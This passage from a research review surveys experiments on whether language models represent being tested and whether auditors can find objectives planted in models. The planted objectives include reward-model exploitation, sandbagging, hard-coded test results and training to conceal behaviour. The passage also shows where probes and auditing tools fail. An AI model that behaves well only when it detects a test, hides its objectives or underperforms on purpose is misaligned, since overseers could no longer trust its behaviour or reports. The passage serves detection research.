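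They then set the top 1% of value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. The table shows the effect on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally solves 75.2% of the problems on a mathematics test. Wanda is a standard method for finding the neurons that matter most to a network's output.

| Layer | Value neurons removed (%) | Random neurons removed (%) | Neurons chosen by Wanda removed (%) |
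|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 73.4 |

Removing the value neurons in layer 2 barely affected two tests of factual recall. One score rose from 42.6% to 46.2% and the other fell from 27.2% to 24.2%. Xu and colleagues see this as a sign that the neurons are specific to reward. But damage is also more likely to disrupt a long calculation than a short answer. If it makes each step fail 5% of the time, a one-step answer avoids failure 95% of the time, but a twenty-step solution does so only 36% of the time. The same pattern could therefore appear if the neurons did something essential for all careful work and were only incidentally linked to value. The researchers call the evidence preliminary. They warn that training the probe on different answers might select different neurons, and that some value neurons may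 simply be ones with unusually large activations.

Even with firmer evidence, predicting success would not amount to having a goal, because a model can predict an outcome without wanting it. Xu and colleagues chose correct answers as the reward and trained the probe to predict them, so a model that was trying to fail could have the same neurons and use them to check that its answer was wrong. In the experiments on games, neither the chess network's estimate of who would win nor the CoinRun agent's estimate of future reward predicted what the network did. The value neurons also seem to exist before reinforcement learning. The sets found in a base model and in two versions later trained for correct answers overlapped by 28% to 29%, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. A model could learn to estimate success from ordinary text, which contains many successful and failed arguments.

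To connect these neurons with a goal, researchers would need to change the estimate and observe the model's choices. If lowering it made the model abandon a sound approach and try another, and raising it made the model persist with a bad one, the estimate would be guiding those choices. Xu and colleagues name this kind of targeted steering as a next step.

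## Experiments on whether language models represent being tested

The context researchers have studied most in language models is whether someone is testing the model or using it. A model that detects the difference could behave well only during tests, like the robot that recognises the inspectors' building.

Researchers can ask a model whether it is being tested, but the question itself can influence the answer. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) draws on twenty closed questions, which it adds to the end of a transcript. Three of them avoid mentioning evaluation, because the word may lead a model to search for keywords. A correct answer shows only what the model can work out once asked, so researchers examine its activations to learn what it had registered beforehand.

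### A direction built from pairs of prompts

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, introduced the method that most later studies use. They worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and a set of about 200 paired prompts. In one pair, both prompts ask whether the model is aware that it is undergoing an evaluation and offer the choices "Yes" and "No". One prompt continues with the first answer and the other with the second. The researchers averaged the activations at the answer separately for the two kinds of prompt, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length one:

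$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{test}} - \bar h_{\text{real}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{test}} - \bar h_{\text{real}} \rVert}.$$

A new prompt's score is the average of $v \cdot h$ over its tokens. Suppose a layer had only two activations, with averages of $(4, 1)$ for tests and $(1, 5)$ for real use. The difference is $(3, -4)$, and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $v = (0.6, -0.8)$. A prompt whose tokens average $(5, 1)$ scores 2.2, and one whose tokens average $(2, 4)$ scores −2.0.

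Studies measure how well these scores separate known tests from known real use with the AUROC, which the work on inserted tasks calls the AUC. Suppose three test prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three real prompts score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The test prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings of a test prompt with a real one, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value well below 0.5 means that real prompts tend to score higher than test prompts. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to all six would not change it.

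Nguyen and colleagues tried every layer on pairs of questions labelled as tests or real use. The best layer scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They chose the layer using the same questions, so its score is somewhat inflated. The two halves of each pair also differ in their answer, so the direction may partly reflect the difference between agreeing and disagreeing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) avoids this problem with 16 pairs that introduce the speaker as either a real user or an AI evaluator.

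### Where the signal lies, and how it changes with size

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, built such directions for 35 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.60 to 0.86. The best layer was typically just before the middle of the network (median relative depth 0.46), but its position varied widely between models. In about two in five models it was in the second half, and in a few it was the last layer. Averaged over all layers, the AUROC was close to 0.5 in most models, so the signal is present at some layers and disappears or reverses at others.

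Studies disagree about how model size affects the signal. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it grows with size as a power law across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The paper left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because of suspected exposure to benchmark data. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions. The best AUROC rose from 0.71 in the smallest model to 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.69 at 7 billion and was 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 to 0.59 as the models grew.

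Manek found a clearer pattern in the position of the best layer, which shifted with model size. It was near the end of the network in Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (relative depths of 0.96 and 0.97) but near the start in those with 14 and 32 billion (0.02 and 0.03). Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt.

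Differences in vocabulary between the two sets of questions could explain the measurements at least as well. Manek recorded the activations as they entered each layer, and in the 14-billion-parameter model the first of the 48 layers gave the best result. At that point the activations are still the embeddings of individual tokens, because no attention step has combined them. The score is therefore an average over separate words, and the AUROC of 0.75 there probably reflects vocabulary. The depth of the best layer also depends on the set-up. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, Manek found it next to the end of the network, while Nayan and colleagues found it at layer 4 of 41.

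In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked models to classify prompts and explain their answers. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90% of the stated reasons concerned the format of the task or details that looked made up. Near 12 billion parameters, that share was about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons concerned the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model recognised. A model's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer, but estimates of each token's influence were consistent with them. In Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium.

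### Training stages and silent models

Heidari and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters on questions from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and on real user prompts. In every model, the best layer distinguished the two with an AUROC above 0.7. The researchers also studied two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. The signal was already present after the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, strengthened the signal, and later stages changed it little. The directions found after fine-tuning and after each later stage were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, where 1 means the same direction. They were less similar to the direction in the base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 in the smaller Olmo and 0.83 in the larger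 one.

Nayan and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked models to classify transcripts. Within a model family, instruction tuning raised the AUROC of the answers by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07. Instruction tuning teaches a model the format of a conversation and how to follow instructions, so its gains may not come from learning about tests.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. Heidari and colleagues sampled 3,000 responses from each model to the MASK questions, and another language model scored them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to a test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0, and nearly all the rest scored 1 (a weak or ambiguous sign). In the larger Olmo, the share of responses with any sign rose from 0.9% in the base model to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. In *Disentangling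 Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) also found that spoken awareness rose substantially in an Olmo 3 model after reinforcement learning.

In many of the other 94% of cases, the models may have said nothing about a test because they did not recognise one. The AUROC does not rule this out, because it describes how two groups of prompts differ and does not show whether a model registered any particular prompt as a test. If the probe measured recognition that models sometimes put into words, models should mention being tested more often on prompts with more test-like scores. The correlation between probe scores and these mentions never exceeded 0.19 at any layer of any model, and in four of the six models a random direction gave a higher correlation.

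### When the probe detects a format

Benchmark questions usually look different from what people type into a chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues had already observed that their probe gave test-like scores to structured prompts, including mathematics questions from real users. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from context by building four groups of prompts:

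- questions from three standard benchmarks;
- real users' opening messages to a chatbot, chosen to match the benchmark questions in length;
- the same kind of user messages, rewritten by a language model as benchmark questions;
- opening lines from a benchmark of everyday dialogues, as examples of tests in a casual format.

For instance, a user's question about why bread dough isn't rising might become a multiple-choice question with four possible causes. The user would still want to know about the dough, so the question would still come from real use.

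Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using only the first two groups, where format and context always go together. A second probe, trained on all four groups, could not succeed using format alone. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

| Prompts | Format | Context | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Benchmark | Test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
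| Dialogue lines | Casual | Test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User messages | Casual | Real use | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewritten user messages | Benchmark | Real use | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe's classifications matched the format almost perfectly, regardless of context. The probe classified almost none of the user messages as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone without the benchmark layout, so formal language was not the cause. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites initially contained stray answers, and removing these raised the error rate from 55–70% to about 95%.

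The paired probe's success shows that the activations contain more than format, since a weighted sum of them can sort all four groups correctly. But the probe could be doing this by recognising where the prompts came from. Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sources it was trained on, so a probe that had learned to recognise the dialogue benchmark's style and the wording of the model that wrote the rewrites would have scored just as well.

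The perfect score on the dialogue lines makes this explanation more likely. The opening line of an everyday conversation contains little or nothing to show that it belongs to a test, so a probe that classifies every such line correctly has probably learned something about the source. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as a test, although all were written for testing. A more convincing experiment would train the probe on some sources and test it on others, with both formats and both contexts in each set.

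### What survives the format control

Devbunova's standard probe was trained directly on benchmark questions and chat messages, so it could learn their format. Directions built from paired prompts are less likely to pick up format, because the two prompts in a pair look alike. Nayan and colleagues tested such directions on Devbunova's four groups in ten Gemma models, and the best layers reached AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75. Some signal therefore remains when format and context vary independently, although choosing the best layer inflates the scores and the doubts about the sources still apply. The models' own answers were less reliable. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 0.68 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.51, close to guessing, on the four groups.

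Nayan and colleagues also report that a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on rewritten prompts that lowered the same Gemma model's accuracy from 58% to 34%. They conclude that rewriting damages the model's answer but leaves its internal record intact. However, the rewrite that caused this drop begins every prompt by telling the model that it is an AI being tested. The model then reasonably classified many more prompts as tests, but the researchers kept the original labels and so counted these answers as errors. A probe that still separates the prompts by those labels is tracking where the prompts came from, and its output does not reflect the most explicit evidence of a test in the input.

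These experiments are difficult mainly because nobody knows which prompts a model takes to be tests. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training a Qwen model to add a section sign (§) to its response whenever it takes a prompt to be a test, without mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. When the prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the share of responses with the sign fell to less than 1% on every benchmark where they tried this.

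They then checked whether ten probes, built on the original model, could predict the sign before the trained model wrote it. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, and the directions built from paired prompts had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. This is strong evidence against using these probes to monitor individual conversations, but the sign is an imperfect label. The trained model wrote it in 99.7% of responses to one multiple-choice benchmark and only 5% of responses to the safety benchmark HarmBench, so the sign also seems to depend heavily on whether the prompt looks like an exam.

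### Changing the signal

To test whether models use these directions, researchers have added them to a model's activations while it runs. Their experiments measured different outcomes, so the results are hard to compare.

| Study | Layers edited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | One | Less than 5% of deliberately hidden performance recovered |
| Nayan and colleagues, three models | One | AUROC of the model's test judgements changed by at most 0.017 |
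| Nayan and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | Three | AUROC fell by 0.123, compared with a change of 0.009 for a random direction |
| Heidari and colleagues | One | Spoken awareness rose by about 0.2 to 1.5 points on the 0–3 scale in three of four models |
| Singh and Chaudhary | Four | 16% to 41% of prompts changed from "test" to "real use" |
| Donnelly and colleagues | Six | Section sign on HarmBench rose from 5% to 41% |

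In the first experiment, Nguyen and colleagues told the model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering towards real use recovered almost none of the loss, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83% of it. They also steered with features from a sparse autoencoder. A feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22% of the loss, nearly as much as the best feature they tried, so a recovery of that size is weak evidence that a feature represents testing.

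Nayan and colleagues tested steering at one layer and at three layers on different models, so the number of layers may not explain the difference in their results. AUROC is also a poor measure of what steering does. If steering made the model more inclined to call every transcript a test by the same amount, the order of its judgements would not change, and neither would the AUROC. A change of at most 0.017 therefore shows that the order stayed much the same, but the judgements could still have shifted. Heidari and colleagues instead measured the level of spoken awareness and found large effects from steering a single layer in some models.

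In a separate experiment, the three-layer edit made the model label every real-use prompt as a test. The edit also changed how many of 200 harmful requests succeeded. The share rose by 7.5 percentage points when the researchers steered towards "test" and fell by the same amount when they steered towards "real use". Random directions had no such effects.

Steering can change a model's behaviour by means other than changing its representation of the context. Feng and colleagues found 5,000 neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B whose activations differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. When they held these neurons at their average values from the rest of the reasoning, the model almost stopped remarking that it was being tested, and it also refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of these remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals,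 and refusals also fell in responses that had never mentioned a test. The researchers then repeated the edit but preserved the part of the neurons' output that lies along a known direction for refusal. About half of the lost refusals returned while remarks about being tested stayed rare, which suggests that about half of the original effect came from disturbing refusal directly.

The effect on behaviour also varies from model to model. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited the weights of three reasoning models to raise or lower how often their output mentioned being tested. In QwQ-32B, this rate fell from 17.7% to 0.8% with one edit and rose to 57.9% with the other. Lowering test awareness doubled the rate at which Qwen3-32B carried out harmful tasks with realistic details, but the size and even the direction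 of the change differed for other models and tasks.

### Why reading and steering give different answers

Suppose that later layers depend on the activations $h$ only through $r \cdot h$, where $r$ is some direction. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes this value by $\alpha\,(v \cdot r)$, whatever the prompt. How well a probe works depends instead on how much $v \cdot h$ differs between tests and real use.

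If $v$ and $r$ are at right angles, steering along $v$ will do nothing, even if the probe is perfect. If they nearly coincide, steering will work even when ordinary test prompts hardly move the activations along $v$. Real networks are not this simple, but the second case fits what Donnelly and colleagues found. Their steering direction predicted the section sign no better than guessing, with a median AUC of 0.485, but adding it at six layers made the sign eight times as common on HarmBench. Adding such a direction may act like telling the model that it is being evaluated, rather than revealing whether it had already represented the prompt as a test.

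The model may also store several copies of the information, so later layers could restore what a single edit removes, as in the Othello network. This would explain why editing one layer has weak effects, but the effects would also be weak if the model stored the information without using it.

### What a test of safe adaptation would need

A model that recognises a practice environment may reasonably use made-up customer names, but it should report its mistakes whether or not it detects a test.

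None of these studies separates the two kinds of change. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* takes a first step by splitting the usual direction into one for recognising the situation and one for choosing an action. In a model trained to act differently during tests, steering with the recognition direction made the test behaviour more common without a matching rise in how often the model said it was being tested.

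In a fuller experiment, researchers would decide in advance which behaviours may depend on the context. They would then copy the record of a test into a conversation that is otherwise identical to real use, and copy the record of real use into a test. If the model adapts safely, this should change the customer names but not its reporting of mistakes. The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with random directions and with edits that don't affect refusal, because otherwise a change in the model's caution could be mistaken for a change in its goal.

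The prompts would also have to separate being tested from the stakes of the task. Nayan and colleagues added different statements to harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. The average compliance rate was 18.0% without a statement, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models had just been behaving better for tests, saying that the situation was real should have raised compliance. Both statements may have led the models to treat the response as important, and a probe trained on either could learn to detect that importance rather than testing.

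## Experiments in which researchers plant an objective or a state and try to find it

Donnelly and colleagues had to train a model to mark the prompts it took for tests, because nobody knows which prompts an ordinary model takes for tests. Learned goals raise the same problem. No program can compute the goals a language model has learned, as one can compute the true position in an Othello game, so a researcher who reports finding a goal cannot check the answer. Some researchers therefore train a known objective into a model, give the model to people or programs that have not been told the objective, and count how often those people or programs identify it. Such models are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

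### The auditing game

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues planted in a language model the objective of getting high scores from reward models. Reward models are networks that score answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. Marks and colleagues taught their model 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, then trained it to exploit these supposed preferences and conceal the objective. For example, if one claim were that reward models favour answers ending with a proverb, the model would add proverbs that no user had asked for. The 52 habits look unrelated unless one knows the objective, so this model is a better stand-in for one with a learned goal than a model with a single odd habit.

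*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

One technique from the study needs no access to activations. Chat models are trained on both sides of conversations between a user and an assistant, so an auditor can have the model write the user's next message instead of a reply. Training to conceal the objective mainly affects the assistant's replies, so the model may reveal the objective when it writes as the user. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams also identified the objective by examining which sparse autoencoder features were active. Since autoencoders were one of several techniques, the game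 shows that features can lead an auditor to the right hypothesis, but not that the auditor needs them.

Auditors did worse in a second game. Jordan Taylor and colleagues gave the auditors five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks, and asked which models were underperforming and on which tasks. Kocher and colleagues note that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

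### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with a language model and the single target model with 56, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four different ways. Some of the behaviours are mild, such as flattering the user or becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. Others could do harm, such as secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results.

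The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to admit to it. In one version the models imitated evasive answers, and in the other, which used a method called KTO, the training also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could chat with the target and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and Sheshadri and colleagues counted the run as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour.

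With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools also relied on prompting. In each, an auxiliary model wrote many varied prompts that made the target continue raw text (58.0% success), write the user's messages (53.2%) or continue a reply that began with chosen words (51.6%). Without the auxiliary model, these techniques did no better than chat alone.

The internal tools included steering, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into likely next words. Another was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The tools' average performance depended on how the researchers had made the target.

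| Behaviour planted with | Trained against admitting it by | Internal tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point apart |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Internal tools therefore clearly beat plain questioning on only one kind of target, where the best prompting tool reached 86.6%. Some tools lowered the overall success rate. Steering the target towards honesty, for example, reduced it to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the investigator followed these false leads.

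Some tools helped much more on particular models than they did on average. On one model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. On models that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, no internal tool helped. Having the target model write the user's messages did help, and the users it invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic.

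The investigator sometimes missed evidence that was present in the activations. For a model that hard-coded test results, the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have made the connection, so these scores probably understate how much information the activations contain.

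Most of the 14 behaviours are also habits rather than goals. An auditor who correctly reports that a model flatters its users has not shown that the model internally represents flattery as a goal.

### Comparing a model with the one it came from

Researchers usually plant an objective by fine-tuning an existing model, so an auditor who has both versions can look for what changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the original model is often public, since many companies build products on open-weight models that others have adapted.

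Kocher and colleagues compare the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. For a token $v$ after a text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}(x),$$

where $\mathrm{FT}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\mathrm{B}$ the original, or base, model. Suppose that partway through a weather report the original gives "cake" a score of −6 and the fine-tuned model gives it −2. The word is still far too unlikely to appear in the output, but its score has risen by 4. Kocher and colleagues find the tokens with the largest rises at each position in many ordinary web texts, then count how often each token appears among them. When they grouped the rises in a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking and programming, one group included "cake", "culinary" and "bakery".

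Julian Minder and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison with activations. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text, then translated the average into words or used it to steer the fine-tuned model. Kocher and colleagues' method found more relevant tokens than this at every mixture of training data they tried. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases. This would give an auditor a good start, but the auditor would still have to work out that the proverbs came from a pursuit of high scores.

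Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original can reveal much of what it learned without showing that it pursues a goal. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) amplifies the difference between the two models' predictions while the fine-tuned model writes, and it recovers planted facts, including exact names and numbers. A language model had written the training documents and repeatedly used the same fictional character, which the method also recovered.

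Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted three objectives in a Mistral and a Qwen model: promoting a fictional dessert brand, Ptolemy's theory of epicycles, and the Flying Spaghetti Monster. To find them, they compared the target model with four other models instead of its own earlier version. They learned a set of features that the four models share, fitted a linear map from these features to the target's activations, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the part of the activations that the map did not reconstruct. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature represented the planted objective. On Mistral, neither an ordinary sparse autoencoder nor a set of features learned jointly from two models recovered the objective.

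Wu and Che also intervened with an edit that reduced the rate of the planted behaviour to zero for every objective in both models and caused no change on control prompts. Unlike a list of tokens, this result is evidence that the models used what the method had found. But each objective concerned one conspicuous subject, and a model can mention a dessert brand at every opportunity without pursuing a goal.

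When a network learns a goal during training, researchers may have no version with the same skills but without the goal to compare it to. If the delivery robot came to prefer blue doors while it was learning to navigate, there is no earlier version that could navigate but didn't prefer blue doors.

### Whether planted objectives are too easy to find

Minder and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject left a trace strong enough to detect in its activations on unrelated text. They concluded that a method could score well on such models by finding a trace that ordinary training might never leave. A goal acquired over long and varied training might be active only where it is relevant, in which case a method that looks for a constant shift would miss it.

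Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the method used to plant a quirk affects how easy it is to find. They trained 61 small models of about a billion parameters, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, the quirks were easier to find in some models than in others.

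Activation oracles led to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases for these models. The figure was 16.3% for new models trained to imitate the outputs of the first ones, and it dropped to 5.6% when the imitated model had acquired its quirk by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For the most realistic training method, which worked the quirk into a developer's original preference data, it was 10.8%. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

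Minder and colleagues had found that mixing in unrelated training data weakened the trace. When Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of relevant and unrelated data, the oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) complicates the objection by showing that poor training can also make a planted behaviour harder to find. Researchers had trained one published set of models to follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car, using only "yes" or "no" as answers. When asked to explain a decision, a model from this set gave no reason, so questioning revealed little. Wang and colleagues also re-examined 19 of the models with quirks about cake, food and submarines. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly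 the logit lens showed its quirk (a correlation of 0.76).

They then planted biases in medical models, such as choosing a low dose for Asian patients, and had a language model audit 163 of them. Among models with the racial bias, higher medical accuracy went with more information about the bias in the activations (correlation 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, keeping more conversational ability went with less information about it (−0.40). The relationship between realism and detection therefore differs between biases, and the correlations don't show that damage from training made the biases detectable.

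Wang and colleagues recommend preference training over imitation, and then averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_0 + q\,W_{\text{target}}.$$

In one model, a bias about age was as common at $q = 0.8$ as in the fully trained version, and it fell below the required level only when $q$ was 0.6 or lower. Averaging brought the model's scores for ability and naturalness closer to those of the original.

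If damage from training can hide a behaviour as well as expose it, planted objectives may not be easier to find than real ones. A tool that fails on planted objectives might then still work on real ones, so auditors can't be sure they should discard it.

### Asking a model what training has taught it

A simpler method is to ask the model about its own tendencies. Models that Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned towards particular tendencies, such as taking risks, could describe those tendencies when asked (cited in Lederman and Mahowald 2026, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*). The AuditBench models also often disclosed their behaviours until the researchers trained them not to. These answers show that training changed how the models described themselves as well as how they behaved, but not that the description guides the behaviour, since a model could learn the two separately.

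In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models' self-reports more reliable. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers can attach to a model. They trained one adapter on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour. They then attached the adapter to models that had not been used to train it.

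On an open reconstruction of the model from the 2025 auditing game, the adapter elicited descriptions of 16 of the 52 planted biases, compared with 2 without it. The model's outputs never revealed that it was optimising for reward-model scores, the objective that explains the biases and matters most for predicting what the model would do in a new situation.

On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best prompting tool, which would leave the adapter with almost no advantage.

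An adapter trained on so many examples resembles a powerful probe that answers in sentences, so its reports need controls too. When Shenoy and colleagues applied it to the two underperforming models from Taylor and colleagues' game, 33.0% of the responses described deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not have this habit. The adapter also worked less well on behaviours that were present before its own training began, which is a drawback for finding goals that a model acquired early. It elicited two such behaviours in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviours afterwards.

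Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the adapter missed some planted behaviours entirely and consistently described wrong ones instead. Their own method detected all seven behaviours they tested and roughly halved the rate of false descriptions, but it also uses the model's fine-tuning data.

### Asking a model about a state that researchers inject

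Researchers can also plant a temporary state, so that they know the right answer on every trial. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models:

1. Record the activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average for requests about other words. The result is a vector for "bread".
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
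3. Add the vector while the model answers, or add nothing in control trials.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injection before mentioning the word, and then identifies the concept.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, though its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. Injecting the same vectors did not lead it to answer "yes" to unrelated questions. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

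With these rates, a "yes" is strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is weak evidence against one. If researchers inject a concept in half of trials, and a model reports one injection in five with no false alarms, the probability of an injection after a "no" is 44%, or $0.4/(0.4+0.5)$.

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment on two very large open models, using 821 concepts. For these models, the table gives the highest rate across layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, and examined how the detection works.

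| Study | Model | Detected (%) | Detected and named (%) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | not separated here | about 20 | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 53.9 | 13.9 | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7 | 12.9 | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8 | 4.6 | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | The same, refusal direction removed | 63.8 | 24.1 | 7.3% |

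Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept seem to be separate abilities. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. A model may name the right concept without any self-knowledge, because adding a vector for "bread" makes it more likely to write "bread", but that effect alone does not explain how a model can report that an injection has taken place.

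In Gemma, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced this ability to a circuit with two stages. Features soon after the injected layer respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise promote the answer "no". The version of Gemma trained only to predict text lacked the circuit and reported injections about as often in control trials (42.3%) as in real ones. In an Olmo model, the ability appeared with preference training. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that signs of detection emerge in the middle layers and weaken before the output, so a model's answers may understate what its activations contain.

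### Doubts about what the model detects

A model may report an injection only because the injection makes it more likely to answer "yes" in general. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this explained the whole effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where the probability of "yes" rose just as much for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Larger models pass that control but not every stricter one. At a setting where Qwen3-235B often detected injections, it also said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still found more "yes" answers to the question about injection than to any such control question in the layers they consider reliable.

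Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a model could detect an injection by registering that something is odd, without information specific to its own activations. They added trials in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often labelled these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not reliably distinguish prompt manipulation from injection. This result is consistent with a general detector of anything unusual, and so is Gemma's circuit, which responds to disturbances in many directions.

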